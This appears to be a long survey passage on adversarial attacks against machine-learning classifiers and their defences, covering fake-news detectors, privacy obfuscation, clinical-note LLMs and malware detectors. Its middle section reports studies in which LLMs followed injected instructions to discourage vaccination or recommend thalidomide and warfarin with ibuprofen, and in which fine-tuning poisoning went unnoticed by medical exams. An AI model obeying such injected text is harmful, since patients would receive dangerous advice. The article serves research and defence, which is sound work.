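The first term is low when the generator predicts the words of real comments well. The second comes from training the generator against another model that is trained to distinguish real comments from generated ones. The third measures how much the generated comments as a whole differ from the articles' headlines. Le and colleagues used headlines because they are short and many people comment without relying on the full article. The last term is low when the detector gives the label the attacker wants.

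Words, like medical codes, cannot be changed in small steps, so MALCOM uses a smooth approximation of word choice during training. Once trained, the generator can write comments for articles that were not in its training data.

Le and colleagues used two public collections, GossipCop with 4,792 articles and PHEME with 5,476. They report that, against five detectors, comments meant to produce the label "real" succeeded about 94% of the time and those meant to produce "fake" succeeded 93.5% of the time. Against detectors whose parameters the attacker could not see, the rate for "real" was 90%.

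The black-box figure depends on an assumption that favours the attacker, which is that the substitute is trained on exactly the same articles as the hidden detector. Le and colleagues argue that different detectors probably share much of their training data, because reliably labelled false news is scarce and fact-checkers publish it. Some overlap is therefore likely, but a platform could also have private training data.

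The detectors were also fairly weak before the attack. One of the better ones was right 74% of the time on GossipCop and 77% on PHEME, while another was right 65% and 61% of the time. About 64% of the PHEME articles are real, so labelling them all real would have been at least as accurate as the weaker detector. The articles also had few comments, averaging about 24 in GossipCop and 10 in PHEME, so a few new comments may have far more influence than they would under a widely discussed story.

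New comments cannot change whether an article is true, so a detector has made an error if they cause it to replace a correct label with an incorrect one. New links or diagnosis codes, however, can change which label is correct.

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) extended this line of research to detectors that use the social context of a story. Its attack uses several agents, trained together by reinforcement learning, to manipulate users' engagement with the news instead of the article's text. The study also describes PETGEN, which generates a sequence of posts that imitates a malicious user's behaviour, and AdRumor-RL, which attacks network-based rumour detectors. A filter that checks each comment separately would have little evidence of an attack that depends on who engages with a story.

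### Hiding private facts from a classifier

Classifiers can also cause harm, as when someone uses one to infer a person's private attributes from public posts or connections. That person may want the classifier to be wrong, and can protect their privacy with the same mathematics used to hide bots.

An early example is Reddy and Knight's 2016 method, which altered social media posts so that a model would misjudge the writer's gender. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with attacks on toxicity scores, where the message must still seem abusive to its victim. A writer hiding their gender may be happy for human readers to guess wrong too.

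Li (2022) developed two methods for this purpose in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a doctoral thesis at Pennsylvania State University. One, Adv4SG, alters the words in a user's posts without access to the parameters of the model that makes the inference. Some measures of word similarity place opposites close together, so replacing a word with a similar one could reverse what the user meant. Li therefore compared several measures. Li tested the method on three datasets and four inference tasks, and concluded that it was "appealing" as a protection against such inferences.

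The other method, AttrOBF, protects users against GNNs, which can infer an attribute from a person's connections even if the person has never mentioned it. A GNN learns to do this from users whose attributes are known. AttrOBF is a poisoning attack because it changes some of those known values before training. Protecting one person may therefore depend on other people being willing to post misleading information about themselves.

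A dishonest user could also use either method, or the techniques that Waniek and colleagues studied for hiding a group's leaders. Whether an attack is justified depends on what the classifier is for and who would be hurt if it failed.

Keeping a fact private is also harder in one respect than evading a bot detector. A bot's operator can often change an account again after a detector catches it, but someone hiding a private fact may never learn that a model has inferred it. Other people can also keep copies of old posts after their author deletes them, so altered posts would have to fool both today's models and any later trained on the same text.

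## 2023 to 2026: language models that read clinical notes

Much of a patient's record is prose, such as admission notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. The attacks of 2018 to 2024 did not alter this text, because the models they targeted took only measurements, codes or access logs as input. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can process the text directly. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on HealthManagement.org, lists summarising discharge notes among their growing uses in healthcare.

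### How a record can contain an instruction

The mortality model that Sun and colleagues attacked takes a grid in which every cell has a fixed meaning. A number in the sodium row is a sodium reading, whatever its value, and it cannot make the model ignore the creatinine row. An LLM takes one long sequence of text instead. If s is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), q is the user's question and r is the record, the model generates an answer y from the probabilities

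P(y | s, q, r).

The model receives the three parts as one joined input. Labels usually mark where each part begins, but the model has learned to follow instructions anywhere in text, so it may follow one in r.

An attacker can therefore alter a record in ways that have different effects on the right answer.

| Alteration | What the record now says about the patient | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
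| Different wording for the same facts | The same as before | Unchanged |
| A planted false detail | Something untrue | May change for anyone who has only the record |
| A hidden instruction (prompt injection) | The same as before | Unchanged |

If rewording a note or hiding an instruction in it changes the model's answer, the model has made an error. The model's answer is harder to judge when someone plants a false detail in the record. If the record lists a false penicillin allergy, a careful doctor who relies on it will also avoid penicillin.

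### Changed wording

The largest test of wording appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mahmud Omar and others at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, measured how often LLMs accept false medical claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study tested nine models with more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models.

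The researchers presented each claim with a neutral prompt and again with prompts built around ten kinds of faulty argument. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, two of these kinds made the models accept the same false claims more often than the neutral prompt did. One attributed the claim to an experienced doctor, and the other warned that ignoring it would have serious consequences.

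The study used fixed wordings, whereas LAVA and MedAttacker searched for the change that would work best against a particular model. An attacker who could try many wordings on one model would probably find more effective ones.

The models were also more likely to accept a false claim in a hospital discharge note than in a social media post. With neutral prompts, they accepted about 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit. In Mount Sinai's announcement, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim influences the models more than its accuracy does. The comparison only partly supports this, because the claims also differed. The discharge notes contained advice the researchers had made up, while the Reddit posts contained common health myths, and a model's training data probably includes many corrections of those.

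### Planted false details

The researchers took real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database and added one false recommendation to each. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

An earlier study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), used 300 invented case descriptions that doctors had checked. Each contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The researchers counted an answer as a "hallucination" if it elaborated on the made-up detail, for example by interpreting the result of a nonexistent test. Six models produced 5,400 answers in total.

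| Setting | All six models | GPT-4o, the best of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66% | 53% |
| Prompt designed to reduce hallucinations | 44% | 23% |

Individual models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. According to the abstract, this range covers all the prompting methods, but it cannot include the protective prompt, with which GPT-4o failed only 23% of the time. Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference. Short case descriptions caused slightly more failures than long ones. The models included GPT-4o and, according to eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, DeepSeek-R1. Their developers have since replaced both with newer models.

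These percentages count every elaboration equally. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this kind of measure because a clinician would respond differently to a made-up citation than to a made-up treatment protocol. They tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist.

An invented test is also easier to catch than most false entries an attacker would want to make. A model could in principle recognise from its training that the test does not exist, or that cold milk does not treat internal bleeding. But diabetes is real and common, so the model would need other evidence about the patient, such as glucose results, to recognise a false diagnosis of it. Someone committing billing fraud would add false diagnoses of real conditions, and neither study measures how well LLMs would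 catch these.

The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies the 2025 study as not mimicking real clinical use, citing "intentional misrepresentation". This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of everyday errors, but it matters less for security, since an attacker would misrepresent things intentionally.

### Hidden instructions

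In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in something the model processes for the user, such as a document or a web page. In 2023, Greshake and others described indirect injection attacks on applications built around LLMs. In a hospital, an injected instruction could change medical advice or make a poorly secured system reveal other patients' confidential data.

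In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that add instructions to the system prompt. They gave models summaries of 200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III and asked about vaccination, diagnostic tests and drugs for each patient. The added instructions told the model to advise against a Covid-19 vaccine, order a list of scans, or prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The table shows how often the models made each recommendation before and after the attack.

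| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4% | 0.5% → 81% | 25% → 89% |
| GPT-4o | 88% → 6% | 1% → 61% | 30% → 94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3% → 86% | 36% → 95.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 83% | 34% → 93% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36% → 12% | 2.5% → 11% | 6.5% → 17% |

Without any attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it to only 8% of the same patients. Switching models could therefore change the advice almost as much as the attack did.

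The attack affected PMC-Llama's drug and scan recommendations the least, although this model had extra training on medical text. Yang and colleagues found that PMC-Llama followed prompt instructions poorly, so the attack's success rate seems to depend largely on how well a model follows instructions. This could also explain why the newer Llama-3.3 was easier to manipulate than the Llama-2 models. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that developers have kept the same basic architecture, and that cleaner training data may have left Llama-3.3 more brittle.

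It is debatable whether this was an adversarial attack, because developers train models to follow the system prompt, and these models did. Still, a patient or doctor who uses another company's medical app usually cannot see its system prompt, so a dishonest or hacked supplier could change the advice unnoticed. The experiment did not alter the patients' notes, so it doesn't show whether the same instruction would work from inside a note.

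Yang and colleagues tested a defence in which GPT-4o paraphrased the input before the target model answered it. This lowered the attack's average success rate by 33 percentage points against GPT-4o but by only 6 against Llama-3.3. The versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o they tested date from April and May 2024, and newer models have replaced them.

The same paper reports a separate poisoning attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful answers. The poisoned GPT-4o recommended the vaccine to 20% of patients and the dangerous drug combination to 60%. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on normal answers instead, the figures were 99.5% and 0.5%. The poisoned model's scores on general medical exams barely changed, so those exams would not have exposed the tampering. The attack became stronger as the share of harmful answers in the training data rose, and it needed a far larger share than the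 few percent of records altered in the work of Joe and colleagues.

### Instructions in a patient's message

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues put the instruction in a patient's message instead. They simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 clinical scenarios, using software to alter one of the patient's messages before it reached the model. In some scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product seem appropriate. In others, it cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a dangerous drug.

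The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack. An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation in the next turn was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation after the attack | Still present two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

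Of 108 attacks, 102 succeeded (94%). Without an attack, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman, but the other two models recommended it every time.

The paper reports success rates of 33 out of 36 for the most dangerous scenarios and 42 out of 45 for the next most dangerous. Its list of scenarios implies that these two results are swapped. Both rates are above 90%, so swapping them hardly affects the conclusion.

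In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time altering the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in five out of five runs against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four out of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the attack, no model recommended the drug. The larger models were clearly vulnerable, but five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often an attack would succeed. Even with five successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 48%. Newer models have since replaced all six in the study, and the researchers did not test any defence.

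*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) examines hidden instructions for models that interpret both images and text. An attacker can put such an instruction in part of a file that a clinician would not normally see. Lee and colleagues cite this work as evidence that prompt injection can increase diagnostic errors.

### Ordinary error in EHR-RobustGym

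LLMs also make mistakes about patient records when nobody is trying to fool them. Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes in *EHR-RobustGym* with 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC database that covers 365,000 patients. They kept 1,008 pairs for testing and used the rest for training. The models worked as agents that could search the database, look at the results and search again before answering.

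Each pair has a "clean" question that the database can answer and a "noise" question that differs in one condition and has no supported answer. For example, a question may ask for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. If the patient received insulin at 9:00 and none after the high potassium result at 10:00, the correct response is that there was no such dose, but an agent that ignores the order of events would report the 9:00 dose.

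In other noise questions, the necessary record does not exist, or a value is missing or contradicts the question's assumptions. An agent passes a noise question only if it declines to answer and has found evidence in the database that explains why the question can't be answered.

| Model | Clean questions | Noise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
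| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% |

Most of these models are newer than those in the attack studies, though several, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors. Telling the models to check the evidence changed their scores on noise questions by −0.5 to +6 points. Training helped much more. It raised a small model, Qwen3-14B, from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noise questions, where it overtook all seven larger models. Some of this gain may come from practice on similar questions, but Qiao and colleagues also report improvements on five other benchmarks.

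The drop from 62.2% to 37.9% came from questions that Qiao and colleagues changed by fixed rules, not from an attack. They did not search for changes that would fool a particular model, and they left the records unchanged. The right answer also changed, from a value to "no supported answer", whereas in an evasion attack it normally stays the same.

The drop is also not an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do. Suppose there are ten ways to alter a record, and one of them makes the model fail. An alteration chosen at random then causes an error 10% of the time. An attacker who can test all ten will succeed every time, while one who cannot make that change will never succeed.

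The benchmark does measure a skill that would help against planted details. An agent that compares a claim with the rest of the database could notice a diagnosis that nothing else supports. Before training, most of these models were unreliable at similar checks.

### Who can write in a record

To attack a model that takes only codes and measurements, a person usually has to be a clinician or medical coder, or break into the record system. More people can influence a model that reads free text. Patients can send messages through a hospital's website, and doctors write down what patients tell them. Other hospitals send letters and reports. Software imports some of this text and may draft notes of its own.

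| Source of the text | What it can add | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Messages, questionnaires, statements that a doctor writes down | Lee and colleagues altered a patient's chat message, not a record |
| Clinicians | Notes and discharge summaries | The 2026 study that Mount Sinai describes added false advice to copies of discharge notes |
| Outside providers | Letters, reports and images | Clusmann and colleagues studied hidden instructions for models that interpret images |
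| Software | Drafted notes, imported documents, text passed between programs | Yang and colleagues altered an app's system prompt; Lee and colleagues imitated malicious code in a browser |

The experiments on discharge notes come closest to an attack through the record, but the researchers gave the altered notes directly to the models. In a hospital, the false text would first have to enter the record system, and the software would then have to select it from possibly hundreds of other notes. Lee and colleagues warn that prompt injection could also reach patients through records that a model retrieves, but they did not test this.

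## Defences and how well they have held, 2017 to 2026

Engineers can make a model harder to fool through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs with their correct labels. They can also design the model so that certain changes never help an attacker, prove that small changes cannot alter its output, or build a second model to detect attacked inputs.

### Training on attacked inputs

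Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss L, a measure of its errors on the training data. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of x, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. Suppose a malicious file has a loss of 0.1 as it stands, and losses of 0.4 and 2.3 under two permitted changes. Training then works on the 2.3. Once that loss has fallen, some other change may be the worst one, so the search starts again.

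In image research, the inner step usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in repeated small steps within the budget, much as the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers did. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) estimate that training this way takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. A variant that needs less computation creates the attacked inputs once, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

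Early results on malware were modest. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a test in which adversarial training reduced a neural network's misclassification rate under attack from 73% to 67%.

One possible reason is the choice of S. PGD changes feature values freely, and most of the resulting vectors match no working program. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on such vectors protects a model against real altered files. Their realistic attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a Windows program and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. This takes about 45 seconds per file, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. They retrained a malware classifier separately for each attack, using altered versions of 1,500 malicious files. MoEvA2, another of these attacks, searches for feature values and can follow rules of the file format,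 but does not build a file.

| Attack used for retraining | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on AIMED's altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without format rules | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with format rules | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 91.2% | 95.2% |

Only the working files helped, and creating four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. The last row shows protection against the same attack that supplied the training files, so it does not show how the classifier would do against other attacks. The comparison also puts PGD at a slight disadvantage, because the classifier was a random forest, which has no gradient, and Dyrmishi and colleagues had to compute the PGD examples on a separate neural network.

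In a test by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training an offensive-tweet classifier on unrealistic adversarial examples, which misspelled words, partly protected it against a realistic attack that replaced words with synonyms. An ordinary classifier labelled 11.6% of the synonym-altered tweets correctly, compared with 19.2% after training on misspellings and 43.2% after training on synonyms. Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell from 81.0% to 77.1% with misspellings and to 78.5% with synonyms, an effect the researchers describe as negligible. They class misspellings as unrealistic because a proofreading tool caught 87.4% of the successful ones, although people who post abuse on social media do misspell words to get past filters.

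In a third test, on a model that detects traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), PGD training raised accuracy on realistically altered traffic from 0% to 100%, the opposite of the malware result. PGD and the realistic attack had both mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they move an input in roughly the same direction as a realistic attack, and about as far. The cosine similarity between the unrealistic and realistic changes was about 0.9 for the tweets and the botnet traffic but 0.39 for the malware. AIMED also moved the malware files much further than PGD did.

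### Searching only among possible changes

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, restricted the inner search to changes a real program could make. They worked on a model that an industrial partner uses in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model classifies reports of what programs did in a sandbox, such as the files they opened and the commands they ran. The dataset had 8,600 harmless programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three families.

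The researchers reasoned that a malware author can make a program do extra things, and can usually substitute one file name or registry key for another, but cannot easily remove an action the program needs. Their attack therefore added and replaced entries in the report but never deleted them. It could add calls to Windows functions but not replace them, since replacing one could break the program. A reinforcement-learning attacker chose the changes, and the researchers retrained the model on the altered reports. They repeated this cycle 15 times, then trained a new attacker from scratch to look for weaknesses the old one had missed.

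| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reports | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 99.1% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Training on possible changes | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are generous, because an average report has about 1,000 entries and ten changes were often enough to fool the original model. The new attacker makes this a better test than most, though it was limited to the same changes as the old one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a given set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. The theorem is sound, but an experiment can only measure the best attacker that training found, so the 0.0% is only an estimate.

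The attack changed reports without rebuilding the programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked on a handful of programs that the changes were possible, and estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. They point out that this favours defenders, because defenders need only reports that a real program could produce, while an attacker needs the program itself.

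*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) studied models that read a file's raw bytes and trained them directly on altered programs. Some of the attacks took more than an hour per file, so the researchers used weaker versions for training and spread the work over 13 servers. The table gives success rates when the model faced the same type of attack it had trained on.

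| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Moving pieces of code and filling the gaps | 90% | 5% |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | 26% | 6% |
| Changing or adding bytes that never run | 84% | 30% |

Training on one type of attack sometimes helped against another, and a model trained on all three types came close to the best result against each. Training on randomly rearranged code did not help, even though the programs still worked. Evidently, it matters that the changes are chosen to mislead the model, as well as that they are realistic.

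Realism may matter less than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues overwrote bytes in the training files wherever this would mislead the model most, without trying to keep the programs working. An earlier version of this method had given weak protection and made the model less accurate. The new version imitated the real attacks more closely and discouraged the model from relying on a small number of bytes. It reduced the strongest attack's success rate from a worst case of 100% to below 20%, and the model still detected over 95% of unaltered malware with one false alarm per thousand harmless files. It needed 91% less computation on average than training on working programs, and it produced more robust models. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that a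 broken file can be useful for training if its bytes mislead the model in the same way as a working file's do.

Papers from 2025 still report trade-offs between robustness, accuracy and computation. *RoMA* (2025) studied models that attribute malware to its makers. Two ordinary models were more accurate on unaltered files than all the adversarially trained ones except the paper's own method. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares adversarial training, which needed about ten times the computation of an undefended model, with a defence that needed 1.76 times. Attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time against adversarial training and 34.4% against the other defence, which detected slightly more of the unaltered malware (93.0% against 91.8%). These are the developers' own measurements.

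A defence can look strong just by flagging nearly everything. The competition rules in *DeepTrust* (2025) exclude any Android malware detector that wrongly flags more than 1% of harmless apps. The organisers measure how much malware the remaining detectors catch after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes. A separate contest uses altered apps that still work.

### Monotonic classifiers

A malware author can easily add harmless content to a file, and in most of the attacks since 2013 the attacker did exactly that. A monotonic classifier makes such additions useless. If every feature of x′ is at least as high as the same feature of x, the classifier must satisfy

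g(x′) ≥ g(x),

where g is the malicious score. Adding a feature can then raise the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

Suppose a linear model starts each app at −0.7. It adds 0.8 if the app sends paid text messages and 0.4 if it reads the contact list, and subtracts 0.6 if the app has a settings page. A positive total means malicious. A malicious app that sends paid messages and reads contacts scores 0.5. If its author adds a settings page, the score falls to −0.1 and the model classifies the app as harmless. In a monotonic model, every feature must have a weight of zero or more, so the score stays at 0.5 or rises whatever the author adds.

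The monotonic model does worse on a genuine messaging app that has all three features. The ordinary model scores the app −0.1 and correctly lets it through, while the monotonic model scores it at least 0.5 and raises a false alarm. Its designers could raise the threshold to avoid this, but the model would then miss the malicious app as well. No feature can lower an app's score in a monotonic model, even though harmless features are often good evidence that an app is safe.

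Incer, Theodorides and colleagues measured this loss of detection on more than a million Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Their model detected 62% of new malware at a 1% false alarm rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted model. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android classifier with capped weights, had a similar loss but offered no such guarantee.

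The guarantee covers only additions to the features. An attacker who encrypts part of a program may remove features that the model relied on. Some feature values also fall when content is added to a file. For example, if a histogram records each byte value's share of the file rather than its count, adding a megabyte of zeros lowers the shares of the other byte values.

In health records, the usefulness of a monotonic model depends on the attacker's goal. If extra diagnosis codes can only raise a patient's risk score, nobody can make a sick patient look healthy by adding codes. But the model would not stop a provider from adding codes to raise the score and inflate a bill. It also could not account for any treatment that lowers a patient's risk.

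### Guarantees from random deletion

Randomised smoothing can turn almost any classifier into one with a provable guarantee of robustness. To classify a patient's list of codes, the defender makes many copies of it, deletes each code from each copy with probability p, classifies all the copies and takes the majority label. The same method works for an account's links or the parts of a file.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label to a share q of the copies, and an attacker then adds k items to the input. In a share pᵏ of the new copies, deletion removes every added item, and these copies look just like copies of the original. The correct label therefore still wins at least

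q × pᵏ

of the votes, however cleverly the attacker chose the items. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, six additions leave at least 0.95 × 0.53 = 0.505, which is still a majority. Seven leave only 0.45. In words, the guarantee is that no set of six added items can change the label. If the attacker can also alter existing items, and deletion leaves a blank in their place, the lower limit is q − (1 − pᵏ), which covers five changes. The defender has to estimate q from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%, and not with certainty.

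For yes-or-no entries, the defender can randomly flip values instead of deleting them. If each entry flips with probability 0.2, changing one entry can make any outcome at most 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely. A wrong label that had 3% of the votes can then have at most 12% after one change and 48% after two, which is still less than half, so two changes cannot alter the predicted label.

Almost all possible links in a social network are absent, so flipping links at a uniform rate mostly adds false ones. In the Cresci-15 network, flipping 1% of all possible pairs would add about 140,000 false links, roughly ten times the 14,220 real ones. A usable method has to flip absent links far less often than present ones, which makes its guarantee weaker for added links than for removed ones.

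Deletion also lowers accuracy. With p = 0.9, the model receives only about a tenth of each record. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested a milder form, with no formal guarantee, that hid a random 25% of a program's executable bytes. It reduced the success of the code-moving attack from 86% to 65%, but detection of unaltered malware, at one false alarm per thousand harmless files, fell from 96% to 56%, which few antivirus vendors would accept.

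The method in the 2024 study of (de)randomised smoothing for malware cuts a file into chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote, without random sampling. Suppose 70 of 100 chunks look malicious. An attacker who overwrites up to 19 of them cannot change the result, because at least 51 malicious votes remain. But an attacker who appends 41 harmless-looking chunks can, because harmless votes then outnumber malicious ones by 71 to 70.

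A certificate can be valid and still fail to protect against the attacks that matter, as the limit on appended chunks shows. The attacks on MalConv added up to 10,000 bytes, so a guarantee against changes to 100 bytes would not have covered them. In a patient's record, adding a single code can be enough to commit fraud. A certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and sometimes the label should change. If a doctor adds the code for a real heart attack, a risk model certified against any single added code will not change its prediction. Gosch and colleagues found this over-robustness in network models.

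### Detecting attacked patient records

RADAR leaves the mortality model as it is and checks each record before accepting the prediction. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on unaltered intensive-care records. It learns what ordinary records look like, so it should reconstruct them well and altered ones badly. If x is the record and x′ the reconstruction, RADAR raises an alarm when any of three quantities is too high:

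1. the distance between x and x′;
2. the difference between the mortality model's predictions for x and x′;
3. the uncertainty of the prediction for x′, measured by its entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the probability of each outcome.

A prediction of 99% survival has an entropy of 0.06, and one of 60% survival has an entropy of 0.67. An attack that barely flips a prediction tends to leave the reconstructed record near the boundary between the two outcomes, where entropy is high. This third check contributed most to detection, and with it RADAR clearly outperformed an image-based detector that used only the first two.

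Wang, Tang and colleagues set the threshold for each check so that 95% of unaltered records would pass. Failing any one check raises an alarm, so between 5% and 15% of unaltered records would trigger one. If one record in a thousand had been attacked and RADAR caught 90% of those, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be for an attacked record.

RADAR also responds to an alarm by reversing the model's prediction, from death to survival or the reverse. This works in a test where many records are under attack. It also slightly improved accuracy on untouched records, probably because the model had often been wrong about the unusual ones. In a hospital with few attacks, asking a doctor to look at the record would be safer.

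The researchers' improved attack was harder to detect than Sun and colleagues' attack when both changed records by the same amount, and smaller changes were harder to detect. But the improved attack's objective did not include RADAR's three checks. An adaptive attacker would add them and look for a record that flips the prediction and passes all three.

### Attacks on the explanation

Some medical models come with an explanation of how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, attacked this explanation without changing the prediction. A doctor might see the correct risk of death but an explanation that attributes it to potassium when the model had relied on blood pressure.

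They attacked RETAIN, trained to predict death from MIMIC-III records. The attack minimises

α · ‖Φ(X̃) − ω‖ + γ · ‖X̃ − X‖₁ + β · (penalty if the prediction changes),

where X is the original record, X̃ the altered one, Φ the explanation and ω the false explanation the attacker wants. The three constants set how much each part counts. To make ω believable, the attacker can take it from another patient. If the prediction flips during the search, the method halves α and doubles β until the original prediction returns.

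RADAR caught every conventional attack on RETAIN but a much smaller share of these. Its design seems to explain the difference, since two of its three checks detect signs that someone has pushed the prediction towards a different outcome, and this attack leaves the prediction unchanged. One version also required the model to stay confident, which defeats the entropy check. The attack also made few changes, so the reconstruction error could stay small.

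Razmi and colleagues then used an autoencoder differently, passing each record through it and computing the explanation from the reconstruction, which had lost many of the sudden changes. On 100 records, this restored explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of up to 50 noisy copies. The attack did not take the autoencoder into account, so the defence has not yet been put through the kind of test that RADAR failed.

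### Network defences under adaptive attacks

How well a defence for graph neural networks performs in a test depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Many attacks add links between nodes that have little in common, so a simple defence deletes such links before classifying anything. Suppose a bot's score is 0.6 above the boundary, and an attacker adds five links that each lower it by 0.3. If the defence deletes all five, the attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose links to similar accounts. Even if these lower the score by only 0.15 each, five of them put it 0.15 below the boundary, and the bot escapes detection.

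In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues re-tested seven popular defences with attacks designed against each one. Some of the defences cleaned the network, and others changed the model's design or training. Most did no better than an undefended model, or only slightly better. The original tests had mostly used attacks that took no account of the defence, such as Nettack run against an ordinary GCN.

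A weak test can make any model look robust, as the neural networks did at first in the PDF experiments of 2013. GraphSAGE, the bot detector that lost little accuracy to RoBCtrl on two large networks, may also be less robust than it looks. Yang and colleagues did not design RoBCtrl for GraphSAGE, and an attack that exploited its sampling of neighbours might reduce its accuracy more.

### Safeguards around the model

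A hospital, an antivirus vendor and a social media platform can each add checks that do not depend on the model's robustness.

| | Hospital | Antivirus vendor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Examine the patient, repeat a test, compare codes with drugs and results | Run the file in a sandbox and monitor it on the customer's computer | Follow the account's behaviour over time, ask for proof of identity |
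| Limits on the attacker | Restrict who can edit records and log every change | Few, since anyone can buy the product and test files at home | Limit how fast new accounts can follow people and post |
| Response to an attack | Correct the record and trace who made the entry | Send an update to all customers | Remove the account and investigate those linked to it |
| Main cost | Staff time and delays in care | Slower scans and blocked software | Inconvenience and wrongly suspended users |

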